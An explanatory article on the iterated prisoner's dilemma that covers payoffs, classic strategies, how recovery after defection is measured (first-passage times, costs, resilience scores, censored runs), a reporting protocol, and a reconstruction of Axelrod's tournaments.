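# Cooperation, Defection and Recovery among Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

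## What is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and what counts as recovery in it?

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game played over many rounds. In each round, both players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each player earns more in that round by defecting, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Because both players see what happened, either can reward or punish the other in later rounds. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use the game to study how cooperation starts between self-interested parties, why it breaks down and whether it comes back.

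The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that in early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. Another mathematician, Albert Tucker, came up with the prison story. In it, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers to let each go free for confessing if the other stays silent. Staying silent is cooperation, and confessing is defection.

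### The payoffs and the single round

Four numbers define the game. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's, with the values that most studies use.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | R, R (3, 3) | S, T (0, 5) |
| **First player defects** | T, S (5, 0) | P, P (1, 1) |

The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S, and each inequality rules out a different game. If T were below R, a player would do better to cooperate with a cooperator, and if P were below S, a player would do better to cooperate with a defector. If R were below P, mutual defection would be better for both players than mutual cooperation, and there would be no dilemma.

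The game also requires 2R > T + S, so that two players earn more by cooperating every round than by taking turns defecting. At the usual payoffs, players who alternate between CD and DC each earn an average of (T + S)/2 = 2.5 per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. If T were raised to 7, alternating would earn them 3.5, more than steady cooperation, so it would not be a breakdown they needed to recover from.

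In a single round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting scores 5 against a cooperator, where cooperating scores 3, and it scores 1 against a defector, where cooperating scores 0. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing only its own move.

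### Why the end of the match matters

Suppose the players know they will meet exactly 100 times. No later round remains in which to reward or punish what they do in round 100, so both defect, as they would in a single game. Both can foresee this, so they know nothing they do in round 99 will change what follows, and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and every earlier round. This argument is called backward induction, and it also works when the length is not fixed, as long as both players know a limit, such as 1,000 rounds, that the match cannot exceed.

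People seldom play this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their behaviour in long matches of known length differs little from their behaviour in open-ended ones until the last few rounds. The argument holds only if each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player suspects the other of playing tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move), there are equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) uses an equilibrium concept in which a player must follow a rule with the same probability at every point of the match. At payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, permanent punishment then sustains cooperation in any match of three rounds or more, because players cannot single out the last round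 for defection, which is where the unravelling starts.

The more common solution is to make the end uncertain. After each round, another follows with probability δ, called the discount factor. Players never know that a round is the last, so defecting now can always reduce their later payoffs. The arithmetic is the same for a player who expects to play forever but values each round's payoff at δ times that of the round before.

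Grim trigger makes that cost as large as possible: cooperate until any defection occurs, then defect for ever. Against a grim-trigger player, a player who always cooperates expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now collects T once. From then on the other player defects in every round, the best reply is to defect as well, and the defector expects

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

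Cooperation is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and so

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for δ is 2/4 = 0.5, at which cooperation and defection are each worth 6 points. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14. The threat of punishment is also credible, because once punishment has begun, each player's best reply to the other's defection is to defect.

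No other strategy can support unbroken cooperation at a lower δ than grim trigger, because a player can always secure at least P per round by defecting, and grim trigger already holds a defector to P forever. Weaker or slower punishment requires more patient players. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) analyses a delayed version that reacts only to the round before last. A defector collects T twice before being punished, so the threshold rises to the square root of grim trigger's, about 0.71 at the usual payoffs. Grim trigger deters defection best because nothing can restore cooperation afterwards, which also makes it the worst strategy for recovery.

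A discount factor above the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because always defecting is also an equilibrium at any δ. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in laboratory experiments and estimated how the chance of another round affects a player's opening move. The effect grew as players gained experience. Raising that chance from 0.105 to 0.895 increased predicted cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in the first match, and from 20 to 81 per cent by the fifteenth.

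### Strategies and mistakes

A strategy can depend on everything that has happened in a match, which leaves too many strategies to survey. Researchers therefore often restrict players to memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Such a strategy consists of a first move and the probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. If each of the four probabilities is 0 or 1, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, which include most named strategies.

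| Strategy | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit for tat | C | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (Pavlov) | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Generous tit for tat cooperates after an opponent's defection with a fixed probability q between 0 and 1. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S. The row for grim trigger approximates the full rule using only the previous round. Under the full rule, a player never cooperates again after a defection, but the memory-one version resumes cooperating if a slip produces CC.

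Players can make two kinds of mistake. In an implementation error, a player makes a move it did not intend. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, model this by replacing each probability p of cooperating with (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where ε is the error rate. With ε = 0.01, tit for tat cooperates 99 per cent of the time after the other player cooperates and 1 per cent of the time after the other player defects. In a perception error, a player misreads the other's intended move. Both players still share the same record of the match after an implementation error, even if neither knows whether the defection was deliberate. After a perception error their records differ, and each may think the other defected first. Failures of memory have a similar effect. *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks* models players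 who, with some probability, misremember what a partner did in one game while recalling another game correctly.

### Three levels at which cooperation can return

The quickest kind of recovery happens within a single match, while both strategies stay fixed. Suppose two win-stay, lose-shift players are cooperating and the first defects by mistake, so the outcome is DC. Because their moves differed, both defect in the next round. Those moves match, so both cooperate again (CC) two rounds after the mistake.

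Learning agents also change their policies, the rules by which they choose moves, so cooperation can return as they learn. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 learners. Each played all the others, then adjusted its strategy slightly in the direction that most raised its own payoff. When all had the same learning rate, the population ended up always defecting. When the rates varied widely, it approached generous tit for tat, and cooperation could recover after a disturbance. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that such a recovery is impossible in their model when all learners have the same rate.

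At the third level, the mix of strategies in a population changes because high scorers multiply, and individual players need not learn anything. In simulations that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1992, most populations moved irreversibly to always defect. But when one of the starting strategies was very close to tit for tat, defectors spread at first and then ran out of cooperators to exploit. The few surviving players close to tit for tat then multiplied, and generous tit for tat eventually replaced them.

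Cooperation can recover at one level without recovering at another. Grim-trigger players might displace a population of defectors and then cooperate in every round until someone makes a mistake. The population would have recovered, but a single mistake would permanently end cooperation between the two players involved. A pair of learners may also resume cooperating after every mistake in a match while their policies drift towards defection.

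### "Recoverability" and its established relatives

Recovery can be defined as a return to mutual cooperation, after one or more defections, that lasts for a stated number of rounds. Recoverability, which is not a standard term in work on this game, can then be defined as the capacity to make that return. The return has to last because mutual cooperation can also occur by chance. Two players who choose their moves by tossing coins both cooperate in a quarter of rounds on average. The time recovery takes and the payoff lost during it are separate quantities.

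Forgiveness is the most familiar term related to recovery, and authors use it in more than one sense. Robert Axelrod, who ran computer tournaments of the game around 1980, called tit for tat forgiving because it cooperates again with a player who has stopped defecting. Wolfe and Plotkin define forgiveness as the probability of cooperating immediately after the other player defects, which is zero for tit for tat. Neither sense amounts to recovery. After one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another error occurs, whereas two win-stay, lose-shift players return to mutual cooperation, even though neither ever cooperates immediately after being exploited.

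Efficiency under noise is closer to recovery. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) calls a strategy efficient if the probability that two players using it cooperate approaches one as errors become rare. It also traces "recovery paths", the sequences of moves that lead from a mistaken defection back to CC. Efficiency describes long-run behavior, so a pair that needs a hundred rounds to return to cooperation after an error still qualifies if errors are rare enough. Error correction is narrower because it covers responses to mistakes but not to deliberate defection. Resilience is the broadest of these terms and covers the return of any system, such as a population of learners, after a shock.

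### What a small game offers, and what it omits

The game is small enough to allow exact answers. A match between two memory-one strategies is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one, with four states (CC, CD, DC and DD). If errors can occur, any state can follow any other, so each state has a single long-run share that a researcher can calculate without simulation. Murase and Baek were able to search all of the roughly 1.84 × 10¹⁹ deterministic strategies that look back three rounds for those that meet stated criteria. An experimenter can also set the payoffs and the chance of another round, which are hard to observe outside a laboratory, and can force a defection at a chosen moment to see what follows.

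Researchers study learning agents in this game because it is small but still hard. Wolfe and Plotkin call it a "natural testbed for multi-agent learning" because the space of strategies is vast and theory does not determine the outcome. In a long enough match, almost any division of payoffs that gives each player at least P can be an equilibrium. Where two learners end up therefore depends on how they learn and where they start, and researchers want to find out how.

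With more than two players, a defection meant to punish one offender also hurts everyone who cooperated. Murase and Baek report that a deterministic strategy that restores cooperation after errors and is never outscored by a co-player must remember at least two rounds in the two-player game and at least three in a three-player version. The minimum grows with the number of players, and as of 2020 nobody had found such a strategy for more than three.

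In the standard game, both players also see every move. In other settings, a player may have to infer the other's move from its own payoff, and if chance affects that payoff, the player cannot tell a defection from bad luck. The standard game also has only two moves. If players can sit out a round for a payoff between P and R, defection no longer dominates, because a player facing a defector does better by sitting out, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Many real interactions also allow degrees of cooperation, such as how much to contribute or return, so a pair could partly restore cooperation after a betrayal and stay at that level.

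## How can recovery after defection be measured?

A few lines of algebra give the exact time two fixed strategies take to return to cooperation and the payoff they lose in the meantime. With learning agents or larger groups, an experimenter has to disrupt cooperation many times and estimate both quantities from the rounds that follow. The estimates depend on how long cooperation must last before it counts as restored, and on how the experimenter treats runs in which it never returns.

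### Two strategies as a four-state chain

In the Markov chain of two memory-one strategies, the strategies themselves give the probability of every transition. For a given current state, let a be the probability that the first player cooperates in the next round, and b the probability that the second player does. The next state is then

- CC with probability ab
- CD with probability a(1 − b)
- DC with probability (1 − a)b
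- DD with probability (1 − a)(1 − b)

Calculating this for each of the four current states gives a four-by-four matrix of transition probabilities, which describes how the match proceeds after the first round. Errors change a and b but not the method.

The two players see the same state from opposite sides. After CD, where the first player cooperated and the second defected, the first follows the CD entry of its strategy and the second follows its DC entry. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) accounts for this by swapping the CD and DC entries of the second player's strategy. It also draws the chain as a graph, with an arrow from one state to another wherever that transition has a positive probability. A pair can recover only if a path of arrows leads from its current state to CC.

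If two players both use generous tit for tat with q = 1/3 and the first defects by mistake while the second cooperates, the outcome is DC. In the next round, the first player cooperates for certain because the second cooperated, and the second cooperates with probability 1/3 because the first defected. The next state is therefore CC with probability 1/3 and CD with probability 2/3. From CD, the same probabilities apply with the roles reversed. From DD, each player cooperates with probability 1/3, so the pair moves to CC with probability 1/9, moves to CD or DC with total probability 4/9, and stays at DD with probability 4/9.

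### Recovery time, probability and cost

Recovery time is the expected number of rounds until the pair reaches CC. Write h(s) for that number when the pair starts in state s. Then h(CC) = 0, and for every other state

h(s) = 1 + the sum, over each possible next state s′, of P(s → s′) × h(s′).

Mathematicians call these first-passage equations. One more round always passes, and then the pair faces the expected wait from wherever it has landed. For generous tit for tat, CD and DC have the same expected wait by symmetry, so

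h(CD) = 1 + (2/3)h(CD), which gives h(CD) = 3.

From mutual defection,

h(DD) = 1 + (4/9) × 3 + (4/9)h(DD), which gives h(DD) = 4.2.

Recovery times vary widely around the average. After a single slip, 56 per cent of these pairs return to CC within two rounds, but about 2 per cent have still not returned after ten.

Recovery probability is the chance that a pair returns to CC. In an endless match without further errors, it is either 0 or 1 for each of the strategies compared below. In a match that may end, it also depends on how quickly the pair recovers. If another round follows with probability 0.9, a pair that needs exactly two rounds recovers with probability 0.9² = 0.81. For generous tit for tat, the probability is 0.75, because some matches end while the pair is still trading defections.

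Recovery cost is the total payoff the pair loses before CC returns, counting the round of the mistake. At payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two cooperators earn a combined 6 points per round. The pair loses 1 point in a round of CD or DC, which earns 5, and 4 points in a round of DD, which earns 2. The same kind of equation gives the expected total, with the loss in the current state replacing the 1. For generous tit for tat, c(CD) = 1 + (2/3)c(CD), so the pair loses 3 points on average after one mistake.

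These equations measure the time until the pair first reaches CC. That is sufficient for strategies that always cooperate after CC, because the pair then stays at CC unless another error occurs. For other players, this measure can badly overstate recovery. Two players who each choose by coin toss take an average of 4 rounds to reach CC, but an average of 1,364 rounds to produce five consecutive rounds of it.

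### Five strategies after one mistake

The table shows these measures for five strategies, each playing a copy of itself except in the last column. The first two columns of numbers start from one accidental defection during mutual cooperation, and the third starts from DD. The fourth gives the long-run share of cooperative moves when each player makes the wrong move 1 per cent of the time. The last gives the strategy's long-run payoff against a player who always defects.

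| Strategy | Rounds to CC after one slip | Cost to the pair | Rounds to CC from DD | Cooperation with 1% errors | Payoff per round against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99% | 0 |
| Generous tit for tat, q = 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 97.1% | 2/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 5 | 1 | 97.1% | 1/2 |
| Tit for tat | never | 1 per round, without end | never | 50% | 1 |
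| Grim trigger (memory-one) | never | 4 per round, after the first | never | 1.5% | 1 |

The ranking of strategies depends on whether recovery is measured in rounds or in points lost. After a single defection, win-stay, lose-shift recovers a round sooner than generous tit for tat but loses more points, because it passes through a round of mutual defection (DC, DD, CC). Generous tit for tat stays in states where one player still cooperates, and the pair loses only 1 point in each of those rounds. After a longer breakdown that leaves both players defecting (DD), win-stay, lose-shift does better on both measures. It returns to CC in the next round and loses 4 points, whereas generous tit for tat takes 4.2 rounds and loses 9.6.

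The ranking by points lost also depends on the payoffs. If T were 3.5 instead of 5, the pair would lose 2.5 points in each round of CD. One slip would then lose two generous players a total of 7.5 points and two win-stay, lose-shift players 6.5. The recovery times would not change, because the first-passage equations do not include payoffs.

A strategy has no single recovery time, because recovery also depends on the opponent's strategy and the form of the game. Suppose tit for tat meets win-stay, lose-shift and defects once by mistake. The pair then cycles through DC, CD and DD and never returns to mutual cooperation (CC). But if the players take turns to move, tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift do correct errors when they play each other, while two win-stay, lose-shift players do not, according to *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013).

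### Cooperation when errors keep happening

A pair that makes occasional mistakes repeatedly stops cooperating and recovers, so its long-run rate of cooperation depends on how often it leaves CC and how long it stays away. That rate can be calculated by finding the shares of CC, CD, DC and DD that stay the same from one round to the next. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) explains that the opening moves of an endless match do not affect these shares as long as errors can occur. Without errors, two deterministic strategies end up in a repeating cycle, and the opening moves can determine which one.

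Errors can also end such a cycle. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) note in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* that players escape after on the order of 1/e rounds, where e is the error rate. According to the first-passage equations, two tit-for-tat players with a 1 per cent error rate take about 150 rounds to get from a slip to their next CC. Two players using the memory-one version of grim trigger take 10,000, because both have to cooperate by mistake in the same round.

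Generous tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift have the same long-run cooperation rate in the table because a slip leads to an average of three defections with either strategy. When two generous players meet, these defections occur in separate rounds. Two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect in the same round, which lowers their combined score more than two defections in separate rounds would. They therefore earn 5.90 points per round between them, compared with 5.94 for the generous pair. The cooperation rate alone does not show this difference.

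Good recovery after a single error also doesn't guarantee a high long-run cooperation rate. Murase and Baek point out that, for some strategies with longer memories, mutual defection is as robust against a single error as mutual cooperation is. Two players using such a strategy return to cooperation after an isolated error, but two errors close together can lead them into mutual defection, and a single further error is then not enough to restore cooperation.

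### Why recovery needs a measure of exploitability beside it

Judged on recovery alone, always cooperate would be the best strategy in the table, because it recovers fastest and loses the fewest points doing so. But it earns nothing against a player who always defects, so the recovery measures need to be read together with the last column, which gives the score against such a player. Tit for tat and grim trigger earn 1 point per round there, the maximum possible, but neither recovers from a slip. Generous tit for tat earns a third of a point less per round than that maximum, and win-stay, lose-shift earns half a point less.

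The defector's earnings also matter, because they determine how tempting it is to exploit the other player. A permanent defector earns 5 points per round against always cooperate, 7/3 against generous tit for tat and 3 against win-stay, lose-shift. Mutual cooperation also pays 3, so at these payoffs a patient player does no better by cooperating with win-stay, lose-shift than by always defecting against it.

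Splitting the recovery cost between the two players shows the same temptation after a single defection. Under always cooperate, the player who slipped gains 2 points and the other loses 3. Under generous tit for tat with q = 1/3, the player who slipped breaks even on average, because its gains from the first and any later defections cancel its losses to retaliation. It also breaks even under win-stay, lose-shift, gaining 2 points in the first round and losing 2 in the second. In both cases the other player bears the whole cost, 3 points in a generous pair and 5 in a win-stay, lose-shift pair, which a total for the pair does not show.

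A strategy that holds up against always defect may still be exploited by another opponent. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, soon earns 1 point per round against always defect. But Yi and colleagues show that it can fall into a four-round cycle with win-stay, lose-shift in which, at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it scores 6 points and its opponent 11. They therefore use a stricter test and call a strategy defensible if no opponent with a finite memory can outscore it over any repeating cycle. Tit for tat passes this test, but win-stay, lose-shift fails because in every two rounds against always defect it earns 1 point and its opponent 6.

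### The cooperative resilience score

Many groups have no single state like CC to return to. Villagers who share a fishery might restore the stock but not a fair division of the catch, or only partly restore both. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for such cases and tests it on Commons Harvest, a simulated orchard where several agents pick apples. The apples grow back with a probability that depends on how many are left on the tree, and a tree that loses its last apple disappears for good.

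The researchers first choose several indicators of the group's welfare, here the apples and living trees per agent, how equally the agents eat, and how hungry they are. They scale each indicator so that higher is better and record it over time in runs with and without a disruption. The runs without a disruption give the baseline curve.

They then divide the disrupted run into two phases. The failure phase lasts from the disruption, at time tᵢ, until the indicator reaches its lowest point. The recovery phase lasts from there until a time by which the group should have settled. For each phase, they divide the area under the disrupted curve by the area under the baseline curve. Calling these ratios F and G, and the lengths of the phases Δf and Δr, the score for one indicator and one disruption is

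J = (tᵢ + F × Δf + G × Δr) / (tᵢ + Δf + Δr).

Suppose a disruption comes at step 20, and the indicator averages half its baseline for 10 steps, then 80 per cent of its baseline for 30 steps. The score is (20 + 5 + 24)/60, or 0.82. If the same fall and recovery began at step 80, the score would be 0.91. The formula counts all steps before the disruption as full performance, so scores are comparable only between runs with the same timing.

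When a run has several disruptions, the method averages successive scores and multiplies the result by 1 plus the change from one score to the next. Scores of 0.6 and then 0.8 become 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, while the same scores in the opposite order become 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues intend this to reward groups that learn from a shock, but it can also give a group a combined score higher than any it earned after a single disruption.

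The last step combines the indicators by their harmonic mean, which is the number of indicators divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.8 but a harmonic mean of 0.5. So if a group keeps its trees alive but lets one agent take nearly everything, its other scores cannot make up for the inequality.

In the first experiments, the team compared groups of reinforcement learners with groups of agents run by GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The reinforcement learners generally scored higher when the disruption removed apples at random. When two bots instead overharvested for a while and then left, the GPT-4 groups scored higher at all three durations tested. After the bots left, apple numbers in the GPT-4 groups moved back towards the baseline, while the reinforcement learners kept harvesting as before.

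Oddly, at the mildest level of apple removal, the reinforcement learners scored higher after three disruptions than after two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute this to the reward for improvement between disruptions. Small differences between runs could also produce this result through the averaging rule, and the plotted curves average only five episodes.

### Human and language-model groups compared

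In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) used the score to compare groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in the same orchard. An overharvesting bot was present throughout. The researchers also removed apples one, two or three times per episode, with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for each apple, which made nine scenarios. Both kinds of group played with and without communication. People sent ten-second voice messages, and the GPT-4 agents wrote messages of up to 50 words.

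Human groups scored higher than GPT-4 groups across the disruption settings. Their scores stayed high as the disruptions became worse, and communication helped them only modestly. The scores of GPT-4 groups without communication fell sharply as the scenarios became harder. GPT-4 groups with communication maintained their scores in several intermediate scenarios, but scored lower when removals were both frequent and severe. GPT-4 groups also tended to eat the last apples on a tree, which people seldom did.

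The team then gave the human groups a harder version, with slower regrowth, that lasted 1,000 steps instead of 250. Groups that could talk scored above 0.79 in every scenario, and about 60 per cent of the trees survived. The researchers did not run GPT-4 groups in this version because they had already used up all the apples in the shorter one.

It is hard to tell how much of the human advantage comes from recovery. The 2024 experiments measured each system against its own undisturbed runs. For the comparison with people, the researchers used one baseline for all four kinds of group, the median of the groups' typical levels. This makes the scores comparable, but a group that always leaves more apples on the trees scores higher even if it reacts to a disruption no better than the others. Both people and agents also played the nine scenarios in order of difficulty, so they gained practice as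 the disruptions grew more severe. Steady human scores could mean that the disruptions hardly affected people, or that people learned quickly enough to offset them. The results for GPT-4 may also not carry over to later models.

The 2025 paper also prints a different formula. The original divides the integral of one curve by the integral of the other over each phase. The printed formula integrates the ratio of the two curves and then multiplies by the length of the phase, although the integral already grows with that length. A group that matched its baseline exactly should score 1, but under the formula as printed it would score about 50, given 100 steps before the disruption, a failure phase of 50 and a recovery phase of 100. Averaging the ratio over each phase would fix this, but the result would still differ from the original. If the baseline is 10 and then 2, and the disrupted values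 are 5 and then 2, the original method gives 7/12, or 0.58, and the average of the ratios gives 0.75.

*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) repeats the later formula and uses the score to rank runs. It then uses the ranked runs to derive rewards for training new agents. An unclear definition of the score could therefore affect what agents learn as well as how researchers describe them.

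A more basic limit of the score in the iterated prisoner's dilemma is that a pair could fall into permanent defection late in a long match and still score well, because most rounds came before the breakdown. The score can therefore supplement the recovery probability, time and cost, but not replace them.

### Coming back, earning as much, and coming back quickly

After a defection, an agent can resume dealing with its former partner or regain its earlier earnings, and either can happen without the other. Shah and Pashea (2026) measured these outcomes separately in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*. Their agent uses active inference, a framework in which an agent keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings and picks the actions with the lowest expected free energy. This quantity is lower when the agent expects to reach outcomes it prefers or to learn something.

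The agent plays a trust game with four scripted partners. In each round it chooses a partner and invests 0 to 5 of its 10 points. If the partner cooperates, the agent ends the round with 10 points plus half its investment. If the partner defects, the agent loses the investment. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent gains from mutual trust and loses if it trusts a defector.

For the first 80 rounds, one of the partners is a trusting cooperator, which cooperates 95 per cent of the time as long as it stays in that state. At round 81 the experimenters turn it into a hostile exploiter, whose rate is 10 per cent. At round 121 they change it back, and the match continues to round 200. The agent does not know when these changes will happen. Shah and Pashea then record three things:

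- **Re-engagement** is the share of rounds after the repair in which the agent chooses this partner.
- **Payoff recovery** is the agent's payoff in rounds 151 to 200 divided by its payoff in rounds 50 to 80.
- **Latency** is the number of rounds the agent takes to re-engage.

Six variants of the agent ran 20 times each. Four differed in the agent's initial confidence in its models of its partners and in how fast that confidence changed. The variant that started confident and revised quickly had the shortest latency, 3.5 rounds on average. It was also the only one whose payoff did not return to its earlier level, with a ratio of 0.989. The variant that started cautious and revised quickly had the longest latency, 14.5 rounds, and chose the former traitor least often, in 53 per cent of rounds. Its payoff ratio was 1.043.

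Payoff recovery is weak evidence about the relationship here, because the agent can earn its points from the three other partners. The payoff also cannot fall very far, since an agent that never invested again would still get 10 points per round, 80 per cent of the 12.5-point maximum. With 20 runs per variant, differences of a few hundredths may well be noise. In the two-player game, by contrast, neither player can switch to another partner, so a lasting breakdown shows up directly in the payoffs.

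The experiment also tests only one side of recovery. The experimenters make the partner cooperate again and check whether the agent responds. In a match between two learners, each may keep defecting until the other cooperates.

### Runs that never recover

Shah and Pashea averaged latency over only the runs in which the agent re-engaged, which were between 16 and 20 of the 20 runs for each variant. Leaving out the slowest cases biases the average downwards and makes an agent look better the more often it fails to re-engage. An agent that re-engaged after 2 rounds in one run and never in the other 19 would have an average latency of 2, the same as a pair of win-stay, lose-shift players that recovers every time.

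The missing runs could change the ranking of the variants. The repair phase lasted 80 rounds, so a run without re-engagement has a latency of at least 80 rounds. If 4 of the 20 runs did not re-engage for the variant with a latency of 3.5 rounds, counting each of them as 80 would raise its average to 18.8. That is longer than the slowest variant's 14.5 rounds, if all 20 of that variant's runs re-engaged.

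Stopping an experiment early can make recovery look faster than it is, even for pairs that are certain to recover. Two players using generous tit for tat take an average of 3 rounds to return to CC after a slip. If observation ends after 3 rounds, 30 per cent of pairs will not yet have recovered, and the average for those that have will be only 1.7 rounds.

Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms have the same problem, since some runs never reach the target. *COCO* (2016), which describes a platform for such comparisons, treats the time of a failed run as undefined but at least the length of the run. Statisticians call such an observation censored. If a pair has not recovered after 80 rounds, the analysis should record its recovery time as more than 80 rounds.

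The simplest way to measure recovery is to plot, for each round, the share of all runs that have recovered by then. *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019) uses curves of this type for optimisation algorithms. Runs that never recover keep the curve below 100 per cent, so it shows both how quickly runs recover and how many fail to. *Switching between Numerical Black-box Optimization Algorithms with Warm-starting Policies* (2022) gives a failed run a time of infinity. Any failed run then makes the mean infinite, but the median stays finite as long as more than half the runs recover. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics, can account for runs that end early for reasons unrelated to recovery, such as a random end to the match.

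A single number is also available. If s of r runs succeed and each run lasts at most B rounds, the expected running time is

((r − s)/s) × B + the average time of the successful runs.

With 16 successes in 20 runs, a limit of 80 rounds and an average of 3.5 rounds among the successes, the formula gives 20 + 3.5 = 23.5 rounds. This estimates how long success would take if one restarted after every failure. An optimisation algorithm can be restarted this way, but two agents that have learned to distrust each other usually cannot. *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) notes that the measure depends on the stopping rule and is undefined when every run fails. In the example, doubling the limit to 160 rounds would raise the result to 43.5 if no more runs recovered, even though the agents behaved no differently.

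Some researchers instead assign each failure a penalty, often ten times the limit. In the same example, each failure would count as 800 rounds and the average would be about 163, a figure that mostly reflects the choice of penalty. Reporting the share of runs that recovered, together with the full curve, avoids having to choose one.

### A minimal reporting protocol

A study of recovery in this game can be compared with others if it reports the following:

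1. **The game.** Give the payoffs, the chance of another round, the type and rate of errors, and whether the players move at the same time.
2. **The disruption.** State who defected, in which round and for how long, whether the experimenter forced the defection, and whether the agents went on learning afterwards.
3. **The criterion.** Before the runs begin, fix how many consecutive rounds of CC count as recovery and how long the pair has to achieve it.
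4. **Recovery probability.** Give the number of runs that recovered out of all runs, with an interval. For 16 out of 20, a 95 per cent interval runs from about 58 to 92 per cent.
5. **Recovery time.** Plot the share of all runs that have recovered by each round, and give the median if at least half of them did. If an average covers only successful runs, label it as such.
6. **Recovery cost.** Add up each player's losses over the same fixed number of rounds in every run, including the runs that failed.
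7. **Long-run cooperation.** Where errors recur, give the shares of CC, CD, DC and DD as well as the overall rate of cooperation.
8. **Exploitability.** Give both players' payoffs when the agent meets always defect, and test it against at least one opponent that defects only some of the time.
9. **A comparison without the disruption.** Run the same agents undisturbed for the same number of rounds, and keep claims about causes modest, since a return to cooperation may say little about what produced it.

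## Which fixed strategies restore cooperation without being exploited?

After one mistake, two tit-for-tat players cannot return to cooperation until another mistake happens to restore it. Tit for tat is still the best-known strategy for the game because it won both of the computer tournaments that Axelrod, a political scientist, ran around 1980. The tournaments had no accidental moves, so this weakness did not hurt its score. Later researchers looked for strategies that repair mistakes without being exploited by opponents who defect on purpose.

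### Axelrod's tournaments and the 2025 reconstruction

Axelrod invited academics and readers of computer hobby magazines to submit programs to two tournaments. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and Axelrod ranked them by average payoff. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. The second had 63, and Axelrod kept the match lengths secret so that nobody could plan a defection for the last round. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it returns to cooperation when the other player does, it is not designed to outscore anyone, and it is easy to understand.

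The code of the first tournament is lost, and only the submitted programs survive from the second. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got those programs running again and played the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's entry (k42r in the code), which came third in the original, won 31 per cent. Axelrod held his tournament only once, so different random numbers could well have produced a different winner.

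Most entries stayed within a few places of their original rank. The main exception was Champion, which fell from second to twelfth. Its code contained a counter that did not reset between matches. Knight and colleagues fixed the bug but could not establish whether it had affected the original result.

The field in Axelrod's second tournament suited tit for tat. Entrants knew that it had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that would cooperate with it. Across the tournament, programs cooperated in 75 per cent of moves. When Knight and colleagues added one strategy from a library of 209 others, tit for tat still won in 85 per cent of cases. It won in 61 per cent with three added and 75 per cent with four. But when all 272 strategies played together, the best original entry, k42r, came 16th, and most of the strategies above it had been trained by optimisation algorithms.

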